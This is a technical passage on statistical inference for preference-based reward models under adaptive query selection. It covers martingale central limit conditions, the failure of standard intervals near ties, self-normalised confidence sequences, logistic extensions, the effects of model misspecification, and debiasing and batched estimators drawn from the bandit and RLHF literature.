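Biases like these usually shrink as labels accumulate. But the standard interval works only if the bias shrinks faster than the standard error and the error is normally distributed. Both conditions depend on the first-order expansion θ̂ − θ* ≈ I⁻¹S(θ*), where S(θ*) is the sum of the scores sₜ = (Yₜ − pₜ)zₜ and I is the Fisher information.

Once the campaign has chosen qₜ, the feature difference zₜ is known and only the label is random, so

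E[sₜ | Hₜ₋₁, qₜ] = (E[Yₜ | Hₜ₋₁, qₜ] − pₜ)zₜ = 0.

A martingale difference sequence is one whose next term always has mean zero given the past. An example is a gambler's winnings from each round of a fair game, where the gambler may change the stakes after every round but cannot make the next round favourable. Scores from different steps are uncorrelated, even though each query may depend on earlier labels. The variance of S(θ*) is therefore E[I], which is simply I when the queries are fixed in advance. *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2021) makes the same argument for least squares before developing a theory that includes logistic regression.

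This is enough for θ̂ to converge to θ* under mild conditions, because the noise in S(θ*) grows roughly like the square root of the information while the curvature grows like the information itself. Normality takes more. Pick a unit vector c and a sequence of scaling matrices Aₙ that do not depend on the data. The martingale central limit theorem says that Σₜ cᵀAₙ⁻¹sₜ approaches a standard normal distribution if the terms are martingale differences, if no single term contributes much, and if the sum of their conditional variances settles down:

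cᵀAₙ⁻¹ I Aₙ⁻¹c → 1 in probability.

In a fixed plan, the last condition holds automatically, because I is not random and Aₙ can be its square root. In an adaptive campaign, I depends on which queries were chosen in response to earlier labels, so the condition requires two repetitions of a large campaign to end with nearly the same information, whatever their early labels were.

Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei worked out conditions for convergence and for normality in 1982. They studied least squares, where the label is a number whose mean is linear in the features and the matrix Σₜ zₜzₜᵀ plays the part of I. Deshpande, Mackey and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate Inference in Adaptive Linear Models*, restate both results. Let λmin and λmax be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the matrix, which measure the information in the least and most studied directions. The squared error of the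 estimate is at most a constant times

log λmax / λmin.

The estimate is therefore consistent if λmin grows without limit and faster than log λmax. This requirement is weak, because even when λmax is 1,000,000, its logarithm is only 13.8. A campaign can therefore collect far less information about some directions than others and still estimate them all correctly in the end.

For normality, Lai and Wei also require a non-random sequence of matrices Aₙ such that Aₙ⁻¹(Σₜ zₜzₜᵀ)^(1/2) converges to the identity matrix and the largest of the scaled vectors Aₙ⁻¹zₜ shrinks to zero. This is the stability condition, which *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) calls "substantially more restrictive" than what consistency needs. In a reward model, the condition applies to I, with its weights pₜ(1 − pₜ). If contrasts are bounded, those weights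 stay between two positive constants, so I and the unweighted matrix grow at the same rate.

### What happens near a tie

A larger version of the counting example breaks the stability condition. The campaign collects 400 labels on one pair, then 1,200 more if the first response is ahead. If that response's true win probability is 60%, it is almost certain to be ahead after 400 labels, so nearly every repetition ends with 1,600 labels and about the same information. If the probability is 50%, about half the repetitions end with information 400 × 0.25 = 100 and half with 1,600 × 0.25 = 400. Making both batches a hundred times larger leaves the ratio at four to one, so no non-random Aₙ can match both values.

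Each repetition computes its own standard error, 0.1 when the campaign stops early and 0.05 when it continues, but this does not correct the bias, because whether the campaign stops depends on the labels. If a coin toss had determined whether to collect 400 or 1,600 labels, the z-statistic (the error divided by the standard error) would be standard normal in either case, and therefore overall. But a campaign that stops at 400 has always underestimated the first response or, rarely, hit an exact tie, so its z-statistic follows the negative half of a normal distribution, with mean −0.80. For a campaign that continues, the mean is +0.40. The overall average is −0.20, however large the batches are, because the bias in the contrast shrinks only as fast as the standard error.

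The coin toss also shows that stability is sufficient for a normal z-statistic but not necessary. *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* (Leiner, Dunn and Ramdas, 2026) describes it as necessary for least squares, which is slightly too strong. Random information can make the z-statistic non-normal when it is related to the errors, as it usually is in an adaptive campaign.

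A single decision lowers coverage only slightly. When the pair in this example is exactly even, the two-sided interval still covers the truth 95% of the time, because the distortions in the two halves cancel. At a true win probability of about 55%, coverage is 93%. Repeated decisions lower coverage more. If the campaign checks a pair after every 100 labels, up to 1,000, and drops it as soon as the standard interval excludes a tie, then in the normal approximation an even pair gets dropped about 19% of the time. Its interval then misses the truth, so coverage is about 81%, and it falls to zero if there is no limit on the number of checks.

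Exact ties may be rare, but at any sample size some win probabilities are too close to 50% for the better response to be reliably ahead. A response with a true win probability of 51% is ahead after 400 labels in about 66% of repetitions. After 40,000 labels it is nearly always ahead, but a response with a win probability of 50.1% is then ahead only about 66% of the time. Convergence to the normal distribution is therefore not uniform, meaning that it happens for each fixed contrast but no sample size is large enough for all contrasts at once. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, point out that this also undermines the bootstrap, which estimates a standard error by refitting to resampled data and is valid only if convergence is uniform.

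### Demonstrations with bandit algorithms

Three algorithms recur in the experiments. An ε-greedy rule usually picks the arm with the highest estimated reward so far, but picks at random a small share of the time. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule adds an allowance for uncertainty to each arm's estimated reward and picks the arm with the highest total. Thompson sampling picks each arm with probability equal to the posterior probability that it is the best.

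Deshpande and colleagues gave all three rules two identical arms, with rewards drawn uniformly between −0.7 and 1.3. They ran each rule for 1,000 steps and repeated this 4,000 times. Because the arms are interchangeable, each gets half the draws on average, so if stability held, the first arm's share would be close to one half in nearly every run. But the share varied widely under all three rules. Under ε-greedy, which made 10% of its picks at random, the distribution of the share had two sharp peaks, because whichever arm pulled ahead tended to stay ahead.

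In a second experiment, Deshpande and colleagues built intervals for the average reward of two equally good treatments, using 5,000 simulated trials of 1,000 patients. The errors of the least-squares estimate were clearly non-normal, and its intervals did not have their stated coverage. Intervals from concentration inequalities, which hold under any sampling rule, contained the true value nearly 100% of the time at every nominal level, but were considerably wider.

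Zhang and colleagues study a batched setting, which is closer to how developers collect preferences because the selection rule changes only between batches. They fix the number of batches, let the batch size grow, and keep every arm's probability of being chosen bounded away from zero. The usual estimate of the difference between two arms is asymptotically normal if one arm is better, but they prove that it is not if the arms are equal, even with only two batches of Thompson sampling.

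The two-batch case shows why. After a large first batch, the posterior probability that arm 1 is better is close to Φ(Z), where Z is the first batch's z-statistic and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the arms are equally good, Z is standard normal, so Φ(Z) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The second batch is then as likely to be split 10:90 as 50:50, however large the first batch is. The distortion is mild at first. With two batches of equal size and no limits on the assignment probabilities, the variance of the final z-statistic is about 1.06 instead of 1.

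In simulations with more batches, Zhang and colleagues found that tests based on the usual estimate rejected a true hypothesis of no difference too often. They repeated each design 100,000 times, with 25 draws per batch and probabilities between 10% and 90%. A separate simulation used 25 batches and varied the true difference. Coverage fell below 95% when the difference was small relative to the noise, a case that matters more in practice than exact equality.

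Even when one arm is clearly best, the normal approximation can be poor. Some efficient bandit algorithms sample an inferior arm a number of times proportional to log n, which is stable in the limit, but Deshpande and colleagues note that the approach to normality can then be as slow as 1/√(log n). This is 0.38 for a thousand labels and 0.27 for a million.

### Which query rules settle

Preference campaigns usually aim for an accurate reward model rather than a high reward during collection, so their rules for choosing queries differ from bandit algorithms. Whether the standard interval remains valid under such a rule depends on how the rule chooses between queries that look almost equally good.

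"Uncertainty sampling" can refer to two rules that behave very differently. One queries the pair whose predicted outcome is closest to even. Suppose two pairs have separate scores and each has a true preference probability of 50%. After ten labels each, the first pair stands at 7–3 and the second at 5–5, so the rule queries the second. That pair's estimate will probably stay closer to even than 70%, and if it does, the first pair never gets another label and its estimate stays at 70%. This violates both the consistency and stability conditions, because the information about the first pair stops growing. A shared feature map helps if labels on one pair also inform the other, but not in directions that the chosen pairs leave out.

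The other rule queries the pair whose contrast has the largest standard error, and its allocation of labels is likely to settle. Each new label reduces that standard error, so the rule moves on to another pair and comes back later. With separate pairs, it equalises the values of N × p̂(1 − p̂), and each pair's share of the labels converges to a fixed value even when every pair is a 50–50 choice.

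D-optimal selection aims for the most information overall, which it measures by the determinant of Î. Adding a query with feature difference z multiplies the determinant by

1 + p̂(1 − p̂)zᵀÎ⁻¹z,

so the rule picks the query for which p̂(1 − p̂)zᵀÎ⁻¹z is largest. In ordinary linear regression with constant noise the factor p̂(1 − p̂) is absent, and the whole sequence of queries could be computed before the first label arrives. The standard theory for fixed plans would then apply. In logistic regression the labels affect the choice only through p̂, which stops moving as θ̂ converges. Several mixes of queries may be equally good, but they all share the same information matrix, because the logarithm of the determinant is strictly concave. With a fixed pool of queries and a fixed number of features, D-optimal selection should therefore settle, even near ties between queries. It could still take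 a long time with 4,096 features, and early estimates of p̂ are poor.

The riskiest of these designs keeps the current best response as an incumbent, pairs it with new candidates, and replaces it when a candidate's estimated reward is higher. If one response is clearly better than the rest, the incumbent eventually stops changing. If the top two are nearly tied, early noise determines which one is the incumbent for most of the campaign, and therefore which contrasts get most of the labels. Such near ties are likely when all the candidates come from one well-trained language model.

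Selecting replies with a reward model, as Bai and colleagues did, raises the same issue on a larger scale. Ties on individual prompts may matter little, since random choices on thousands of prompts can average out, but a tie in a feature shared across prompts does not. If annotators are indifferent to bullet points, the estimated coefficient is pure noise, but its sign can decide which of two otherwise equal replies enters the next round on every prompt. Most replies in one repetition of the campaign would then have bullet points, while most in another would not.

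A smoother rule can prevent this. Suppose two candidates are truly tied and a campaign chooses the first with probability σ(d̂), where d̂ is its estimated lead. After 400 comparisons of each candidate with a common reference, the standard error of d̂ is about 0.14, so a lead of one standard error gives the first candidate a share of 53.5%. After 40,000 comparisons each, a one-standard-error lead gives it 50.4%, so the share converges to one half. Thompson sampling's probabilities also vary smoothly with the data in any one round, but that isn't enough to make the share converge. A lead of one standard error gives the first candidate 84% at both sample sizes, because the rule becomes more sensitive as fast as the estimate becomes more precise.

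Guo and Xu (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, recommend smooth allocation rules over rules that always choose the arm with the highest estimate. They also write that stability is typically not hard to establish when the model is correct, whereas Leiner and colleagues write that it typically fails for common bandit algorithms when arms are equal. Both statements can hold if Guo and Xu mean problems without ties. Their concern is that a wrong model can prevent a rule from settling even when it would settle under a correct model.

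### Does the likelihood make the query rule irrelevant?

A Bayesian statistician may object to all of this, because the query rule does not appear in the likelihood. The probability of the whole record factors into

∏ₜ P(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁) × ∏ₜ P(Yₜ | qₜ, θ).

If the campaign chooses queries using only the recorded history and its own randomisation, the first product does not contain θ, so it cancels when one compares the likelihoods of two values of θ. A win followed by a loss has likelihood p(1 − p), whether the second query was planned or depended on the first label. The estimate θ̂ and the matrix Î are also the same in both cases. By the likelihood principle, the evidence about θ should be the same too.

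The factorisation holds unless someone picks queries using information about the rewards that the record leaves out. When it holds and the model and prior are correct, ordinary Bayesian updating needs no correction for adaptive queries. In the counting example, with a uniform prior on the win probability, the posterior mean is 1/3 after a loss, 3/4 after two wins and 1/2 after a win and a loss. Under that prior the three records have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the posterior mean averages 1/2, which is the prior mean.

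Coverage is instead an average over the records that the campaign could have produced with θ fixed, and the query rule determines how often each record occurs. With the win probability fixed at 0.5, the same three records have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the average posterior mean is 0.479. A 95% credible interval contains the true θ 95% of the time when θ is drawn from the prior, but for a particular θ it may do so more or less often.

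With a flat prior on the contrast and a few hundred labels, the 95% credible interval is almost identical to the standard interval. But in the campaign that checks a pair up to ten times, that interval covers an even pair's true contrast only about 81% of the time. The 95% credible statement still holds under the flat prior because that prior gives near ties almost no weight. If many of a campaign's pairs are nearly tied, the flat prior is wrong. A prior that matched the actual spread of contrasts would pull the estimates toward zero and restore 95% coverage on average over pairs. An analyst who wants 95% coverage for each contrast still has to account for how the campaign chose its queries.

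## From 2011: confidence sets valid under any query rule

An analyst can restore coverage by making the interval wide enough to hold under every query rule that uses only past data. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved the best-known result of this kind in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2011). Their bandit algorithm uses a confidence region to choose each action, so the region has to contain the true parameter even though the region influences the data. They note that several earlier papers made mistakes by overlooking this dependence. Their result holds at every sample size, not just in the limit, and doesn't need the stability condition.

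### Why the bound holds for every query rule

The 2011 theorem concerns the linear model Yₜ = θ*ᵀzₜ + ηₜ, where the label is a number and ηₜ is noise. Given the past and the current query, the noise must have mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R:

E[exp(aηₜ) | past, zₜ] ≤ exp(a²R²/2) for every number a.

Binary labels always satisfy this condition with R = 1/2, because the noise Yₜ − pₜ lies in an interval of length 1.

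Write Sₜ for the sum of ηₛzₛ up to step t, Vₜ for the sum of zₛzₛᵀ, and V̄ₜ = λI + Vₜ, where λ is a positive number chosen in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at all t simultaneously:

SₜᵀV̄ₜ⁻¹Sₜ ≤ 2R² log(√(det V̄ₜ / det λI) / δ).

The bound is called self-normalised because it measures a random sum against a matrix built from the same random queries.

For R = 1 and a fixed vector b, the proof treats exp(bᵀSₜ − ½bᵀVₜb) as a gambler's fortune after t labels. The fortune starts at 1, and each label multiplies it by exp(bᵀzₜηₜ − ½(bᵀzₜ)²). By the condition on the noise, the expected value of this factor is at most 1. This holds under any query rule because zₜ is known before the noise is drawn.

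The proof then averages the fortunes over all b, drawn from a normal distribution with covariance (λI)⁻¹. The average fortune has a closed form:

√(det λI / det V̄ₜ) × exp(½SₜᵀV̄ₜ⁻¹Sₜ).

If the bound fails at some step, this average exceeds 1/δ at that step. If the gambler stops the first time that happens, the expected fortune on stopping is still at most 1, so the probability of ever exceeding 1/δ is at most δ. The argument doesn't require Vₜ to approach a limit, so it still holds when the information is random.

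To get a region for θ*, let θ̂ₜ be the least-squares estimate with a penalty λ‖θ‖², and suppose that θ* has length at most B. Then θ* lies in the ellipsoid

√((θ̂ₜ − θ)ᵀV̄ₜ(θ̂ₜ − θ)) ≤ βₜ, with βₜ = R√(2 log(√(det V̄ₜ / det λI) / δ)) + √λB.

The last term accounts for the penalty shrinking the estimate toward zero. The interval for a contrast is θ̂ₜᵀz ± βₜ√(zᵀV̄ₜ⁻¹z), and it holds for every z and every t at once. Statisticians call a series of sets with this guarantee a confidence sequence. An analyst can therefore stop whenever the results look clear, or report an interval for whichever response ranks highest. If campaigns keep checking an evenly matched pair without limit, at most 5% will ever declare a winner using a 95% confidence sequence, whereas all of them eventually will using the standard interval.

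This protection requires wider intervals as the number of features rises. Suppose 118,000 comparisons, the size of Anthropic's helpfulness data, spread their information evenly over 4,096 features, with λ = 1 and feature differences of length 1. The logarithmic part of βₜ is then 118R, while the standard interval multiplies the noise's standard deviation by 1.96. Much of the increase comes from covering all contrasts at once, which would require a multiplier of 65 even if the queries were fixed in advance and the noise were normal.

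### From linear to logistic models

The bound also applies to the scores of a logistic model, since they too have mean zero given the past. Using the scores to bound the error in θ is harder, though. A change in the contrast u moves the expected label by the same amount everywhere in a linear model, but in a logistic model the effect depends on the slope σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which is 0.25 at u = 0, 0.045 at u = 3 and 0.0066 at u = 5.

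The simplest solution is to assume that no contrast exceeds some size M and to use the smallest possible slope throughout. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, cite a 2010 paper by Filippi and colleagues for this assumption. It multiplies the radius by the largest possible inverse slope,

κ = 2 + eᴹ + e⁻ᴹ,

which is 22 for M = 3, 150 for M = 5 and about 22,000 for M = 10. Even an interval for a nearly even pair then widens by this factor, simply because some other pair might have a large contrast.

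Faury and colleagues removed κ from the radius in 2020, a result that *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) restates. They replaced V̄ₜ with λI + Σσ′(θᵀzₜ)zₜzₜᵀ, the Fisher information plus the penalty, so that each score counts in proportion to its variance. With a suitable λ, the radius grows roughly like √(d log t), where d is the number of features.

Large contrasts are still hard to estimate from comparisons, and the standard interval has the same problem. Contrasts of 5 and 6 correspond to win probabilities of 99.3% and 99.8%, which take many labels to tell apart. A label at a contrast of 5 provides about 1/38 as much information as a label on an even pair.

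Another approach uses the likelihood directly. Before each label arrives, a forecasting rule assigns it a probability using only past data. For each candidate θ, the method divides the probability that the forecasts gave to the whole record by the record's probability under θ. If θ is the true parameter, this ratio behaves like the gambler's fortune, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The confidence set contains every θ whose ratio is still below 1/δ. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) traces the method at least as far back as Robbins and Siegmund in 1970, and points out that better forecasts give smaller sets.

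*Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (2023) builds confidence sets for logistic models from the likelihood, and *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (2024) extends the approach to a wider family of models. *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) gives confidence ellipsoids for logistic regression that hold without first requiring enough queries in every direction.

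### One dataset, several widths

The 400 labels on one pair, with 240 wins for y₁, illustrate how wide the intervals from these methods are. The self-normalised bound, applied to the scores with λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, implies that 240 differs from 400p by at most 34.7, where p is the true win probability. So p lies within 0.087 of 0.6.

For the likelihood method, let the forecast for each label be (wins so far + 1)/(labels so far + 2). The resulting set contains every contrast whose log-likelihood is within 5.79 of the maximum. The 95% level accounts for log 20 = 3.00 of that margin, and the other 2.79 is needed because p must be learned while forecasting. A standard interval uses a margin of about 1.92.

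| Method | Interval for the contrast | Width relative to standard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard interval | 0.205 to 0.606 | 1 |
| Likelihood ratio against running forecasts | 0.061 to 0.758 | 1.7 |
| Self-normalised bound on the scores | 0.053 to 0.785 | 1.8 |
| Same bound with the smallest slope, M = 3 | −1.51 to 2.32 | 9.6 |

With M = 5, the last method gives a half-width of 13, so its interval adds nothing to the assumption that the contrast is at most 5. The other two intervals that are valid under any query rule still exclude a tie, and they need no assumed limit on the contrast. Their width relative to the standard interval grows slowly with the number of labels. At 40,000 labels and the same win rate, the self-normalised interval is 2.1 times as wide as the standard one.

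Most published comparisons are between new confidence sets and older ones. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compare their radius with that of a 2008 set by Dani and colleagues. With two features, 1,000 evenly spread observations of length 1 and δ = 0.05, the two formulas give 4.3R and 172R respectively, without the penalty term. These sets compare less favourably with large-sample intervals, as in the simulated trials by Deshpande and colleagues. Methods developed since 2018 give narrower large-sample intervals but require conditions on the query probabilities.

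### What papers on preference learning prove

Many papers on preference learning use confidence sets, but often only as a step toward another result, such as a regret bound or a sample-size bound. A regret bound limits the reward lost during learning, and a sample-size bound gives a number of labels sufficient for some goal. Proofs of both can use a set whose radius contains an unspecified constant. A coverage result concerns an interval that an analyst can report from the data in hand, and an analyst can't compute one from a set with an unknown constant.

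Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove an error bound for the Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards. Let Σ be the average of zₜzₜᵀ over n queries. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ̂ − θ*)) ≤ C√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

This is a coverage statement for one sample size, but the paper doesn't give a value for C. The constant 1/γ plays the role of κ and grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. The exponent printed in the lemma is LB, where L bounds the length of a response's feature vector. But two scores of size up to LB can differ by as much as 2LB, which is the exponent in the paper's theorem for rankings split into pairs.

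The lemma also treats the queries as given, which suits a dataset collected in advance. In an adaptive campaign, the list of queries carries information about the labels. If a campaign repeats a query only after a win, then given a list that contains the repeat, the first label was a win with probability 1. A remark in the paper suggests using the bound to choose queries online, but that would need a martingale argument like the one from 2011.

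Zhu and colleagues use their set to choose a policy pessimistically, picking the one whose lowest value over all θ in the set is highest. Their bound on this policy's loss relative to the best policy depends on how well the data cover the best policy's responses, not on how well they cover other responses. In one example with four actions, choosing by the estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average however many labels there are, while the loss from the pessimistic choice shrinks like 1/√n.

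The lower bound also needs a reference point, because comparisons only give information about differences between scores. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first coordinate, so the penalty on either response's own score can become arbitrarily large as λ shrinks. Subtracting (1, 0) from both feature vectors fixes this. The paper suggests subtracting the most common feature vector in the data.

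Ji and colleagues study a system that collects a label only when the estimated contrast is uncertain enough. Their main theorem bounds regret at roughly d²/Δ and the number of labels at roughly d²/Δ², where Δ is the smallest nonzero gap between the best response to a prompt and any other. Neither bound grows with the number of prompts. However, the algorithm requires Δ as an input, and near ties make the bounds very large.

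A lemma in Ji and colleagues' proof does give coverage under adaptive queries, with the full factor κ in the radius. It doesn't apply to the practical version of the algorithm, which trains a language model on 32,000 human labels instead of 62,000 and fills in the rest with the model's own predictions. A predicted label isn't a draw from an annotator, so its score need not have mean zero. They acknowledge that their theory does not cover this version.

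In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) query the prompt and pair of responses whose contrast has the largest standard error. They prove a coverage lemma for adaptive queries, again with an unspecified constant. Their main theorem shows that the final policy's loss on the worst prompt is at most of order √κ × d/√T after T labels, up to logarithms and a factor for the size of θ*. They believe the √κ is unavoidable when loss is measured in rewards, although bandit papers that measure loss in win probabilities have moved κ into a lower-order term.

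Das and colleagues show why active selection can help by constructing a case with N prompts, one of which depends on a feature direction that the others never test. If N is 10,000 and a campaign draws 500 prompts at random, then in at least 90% of repetitions it misses that prompt and records only wins. The fitted model then prefers the wrong response on that prompt. A confidence set would reveal this failure because it stays wide in directions without queries. In their experiments, active selection produced better reward models than random selection with the same number of labels, but they did not check coverage.

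In February 2026, Zhao and Jun proposed a nearly optimal method in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They want a model that predicts the preferred response correctly for every pair in a fixed pool, with probability at least 1 − δ. The leading term in their sample-size bound comes from the pair with the largest ratio

zᵀH⁻¹z / (θ*ᵀz)²,

where H is the average information per label. The method divides its labels among the pairs so as to make this largest ratio as small as possible. A pair with a large contrast can keep a wide interval, since the interval already excludes zero. Up to logarithms, the leading term is within a constant of the best possible. That constant is at most 2.8 if no contrast exceeds 3, and 19 if the limit is 5.

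The full bound contains other terms, including one for a warm-up phase that comes to more than 400 billion labels for 4,096 features. Zhao and Jun also offer a greedy rule without a warm-up, which queries the pair whose interval extends furthest past zero. In an example with d separate pairs, one with a contrast of ε and the rest with contrasts of 1, the greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels, while a rule based only on interval widths needs about d/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels for the greedy rule and 10,000 for the width-based rule, before constants and logarithms.

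Neither result guarantees coverage for a confidence set built from the adaptive data. The confidence bound that Zhao and Jun use requires queries fixed in advance, so their main method collects a list of queries adaptively, asks all of them again, and fits the final model only to the new labels. They write that the 2011 bound has the same restriction, but its theorem lets each query depend on everything that came before. An analyst with a correct model could therefore build a valid confidence set from the original labels, though it would probably be wider.

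### Where the proof needs the correct model

All these guarantees require the model to be correct. The betting argument requires the prediction error Yₜ − σ(θᵀzₜ) to have mean zero given the past and the current query. For the best-fitting parameter θ°, the mean error on a query q with feature difference z is π(q) − σ(θ°ᵀz), where π(q) is the true choice probability. The product of this mean error and z averages to zero over the query distribution that defines θ°, but it can be nonzero for individual queries. An adaptive rule can therefore favour queries whose products all shift the sum of the scores in the same direction.

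In the earlier example with facts, the true contrast is 1.5 whether the responses differ by one fact or three, and an even mix of the two gives a best-fitting coefficient of 0.64 per fact. Suppose a campaign starts to query only pairs that differ by one fact. The first response wins 81.8% of the time, but a coefficient of 0.64 predicts 65.5%, so each label adds 0.163 to the expected sum of errors. After 400 labels the sum is about 65, but the self-normalised bound is only 34.7, so the set excludes 0.64 in nearly every repetition.

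The set also fails to cover the actual contrasts. With those 400 labels, it would typically range from 1.00 to 2.25 for the coefficient. For a pair that differs by three facts, this gives a contrast between 3.0 and 6.7, but the true contrast is 1.5. More labels would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Likelihood-ratio sets also depend on the model being correct. *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making* (Emmenegger, Mutný and Krause, 2023) describes the coverage of its sets as "model-agnostic", but also says that the method is especially suitable for well-specified likelihoods. The method works with many kinds of likelihood, but the ratio has the required expected value only if the labels follow the likelihood at the true parameter.

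### Enlarging the set for a known model error

Suppose an analyst knows that some θ predicts every choice probability to within ε. The prediction errors then add at most ε√t to the length of the score sum, measured by V̄ₜ⁻¹, whichever queries the campaign chooses, so adding ε√t to the set's radius restores coverage of that θ. *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* (2021) proves a result of this kind for the linear model, with a correction that grows over time. Since √(zᵀV̄ₜ⁻¹z) shrinks at best like 1/√t, the extra width of the interval doesn't shrink to zero with more data.

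In a logistic example, suppose the 400 labels come from different prompts, the two responses always differ by one unit of a single feature, and y₁ wins 240 times. The model gives all these pairs the same win probability, while the true probabilities may differ from it by up to ε. The self-normalised interval for the model's probability becomes 0.6 ± (0.087 + ε). With ε = 0.05, the interval for the contrast runs from −0.15 to 1.03 and no longer excludes a tie. Even with unlimited labels and the same win rate, it would still run from 0.20 to 0.62, about the width of the standard interval from 400 labels.

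The bound ε has to come from outside the data, because labels don't measure the model's error on pairs that nobody queried. In the earlier cycle among responses A, B and C, a model fitted only to A–B and B–C matches both pairs perfectly. An analyst who estimated ε from that fit would choose zero, even though the model predicts the wrong winner between A and C. Held-out labels from the same two pairs wouldn't reveal this error.

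An analyst without a credible value for ε can report how large ε would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example with 400 prompts, the interval excludes a tie only if ε is below 0.013. The finding that annotators favour the feature therefore depends on the model being accurate to within 1.3 percentage points on every query.

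## From 2018: debiasing and reweighting to restore normal intervals

The 2011 confidence sets are valid under every query rule, so they stay wide even when the actual rule distorted the data only slightly. An analyst who knows something about the rule can often get a narrower interval by changing the estimate instead. Several methods published since 2018 produce an estimate whose error, divided by a computable standard error, is close to standard normal even if near ties make the amount of information vary between repetitions. All assume a correct model.

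### Online debiasing

Deshpande and colleagues, who presented their method at a conference in 2018, start from the least-squares estimate θ̂ in the linear model Yₜ = θ*ᵀzₜ + ηₜ. They add a weighted sum of its prediction errors:

θ̂ᵈ = θ̂ + Σₜ wₜ(Yₜ − θ̂ᵀzₜ).

Each weight wₜ is a vector that may depend on the past and on the current query, but not on the label Yₜ or anything later. Substituting the model for Yₜ splits the error into two parts:

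θ̂ᵈ − θ* = (Id − Σₜ wₜzₜᵀ)(θ̂ − θ*) + Σₜ wₜηₜ,

where Id is the identity matrix. The terms of the last sum are martingale differences, so that sum has mean zero under any query rule. The other part is the least-squares error, including any bias from adaptive querying, multiplied by a matrix that the analyst wants to make small. Least squares itself amounts to using weights that make this matrix exactly zero, but those weights depend on queries still to come.

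The method instead chooses each wₜ as soon as the query is known. It minimises the squared size of the matrix that remains, plus λ times the squared length of wₜ. If R is the matrix remaining before step t, the solution is

wₜ = Rzₜ/(λ + ‖zₜ‖²).

A larger λ gives smaller weights, which reduces the noise but leaves more of the original bias.

The earlier campaign, which collects 400 labels on one pair and 1,200 more if the first response is ahead, illustrates the correction. Let θ be the win probability, so that zₜ = 1 for every label, and let λ = 100. The weights shrink geometrically, so the 400th label has about 1/53 the weight of the first. After 400 labels, only 1.9% of the least-squares error remains. If the campaign continues, the next 1,200 labels share the remaining 1.9% of the weight, so the decision to continue hardly affects the estimate. For an even pair, the standard error is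 0.035 whether or not the campaign continues.

This stability arises because the estimator nearly ignores the later labels. The standard interval for the win probability would use a standard error of 0.025 after 400 labels and 0.0125 after 1,600, so the debiased interval is 1.4 times as wide after 400 labels and 2.8 times as wide after 1,600. Zhang and colleagues examine the same estimator in their 2020 paper to explain why its tests have relatively low power.

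The choice of λ depends on how much the campaign explored. The bias is negligible if λ is slightly smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of Σₜ zₜzₜᵀ, which measures the information in the least-studied direction. The analyst needs only a high-probability lower bound on that eigenvalue, not the probability of each query. The theory also allows exploration to become rare. Up to a constant and logarithmic factors, about 1,000 exploratory queries in a million are enough if they cover every direction.

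In the simulated trials with two equally good treatments, Deshpande and colleagues set λ by simulating each bandit algorithm and taking the 5th percentile of the smallest eigenvalue. The debiased intervals had better coverage than the standard ones throughout, and often reached the nominal level, but they were wider. Compared with intervals from the 2011 bound, they were narrower under the UCB rule. Under ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, they were narrower than the 2011 intervals at moderate confidence levels and about as wide at high ones.

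The paper proves that the variance of the weighted noise stabilizes when every query tests one of a few orthogonal directions, as in a bandit with separate arms. For general features, the normal limit relies on a more technical condition, which the paper describes as often difficult to check. Reward models fall into the general case because their feature differences are not orthogonal.

Using a single λ also wastes information. If one arm has 100 labels and another has 100,000, λ must stay below 100, and both arms get about the same standard error. Khamaru and colleagues aim for near-optimal widths by changing the scale of the correction:

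θ̂ᵈ = θ̂ + (Σₜ zₜzₜᵀ)^(−1/2) Σₜ wₜ(Yₜ − θ̂ᵀzₜ).

The matrix in front shrinks the noise in each direction according to how much information was collected in that direction. In the example, the better-studied arm could have a standard error about 32 times smaller than the other arm's.

Both papers study linear models. In a logistic model, the prediction error depends on the error in θ through the slope σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which is unknown when the label arrives. Estimating the slope from the full dataset would make the weights depend on future labels. Leiner and colleagues cite later extensions to partially linear models and general estimating equations.

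### Estimating within batches

If a campaign changes its query rule only between batches, the queries within each batch follow a fixed plan given the earlier data, so the classical theory applies to each batch separately. Zhang and colleagues based their 2020 method on this.

Suppose the target is the difference Δ between two arms, such as the win rates of two responses against a common reference. In batch b, the analyst computes the estimate Δ̂_b and its standard error s_b from that batch's labels only. If the batch is large, (Δ̂_b − Δ)/s_b is approximately standard normal whatever happened earlier, and the values from different batches are therefore approximately independent. With B batches, their sum divided by √B is also standard normal. Solving for Δ gives the interval

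(Σ Δ̂_b/s_b) / (Σ 1/s_b) ± 1.96 × √B / (Σ 1/s_b).

Standardising each batch's estimate before combining them gives every batch the same influence on the combined z-statistic. Weighting each batch by 1/s_b² is more familiar and is optimal when the standard errors are fixed. Here the standard errors depend on earlier labels, so those weights would bring back the non-normality that batching was meant to remove.

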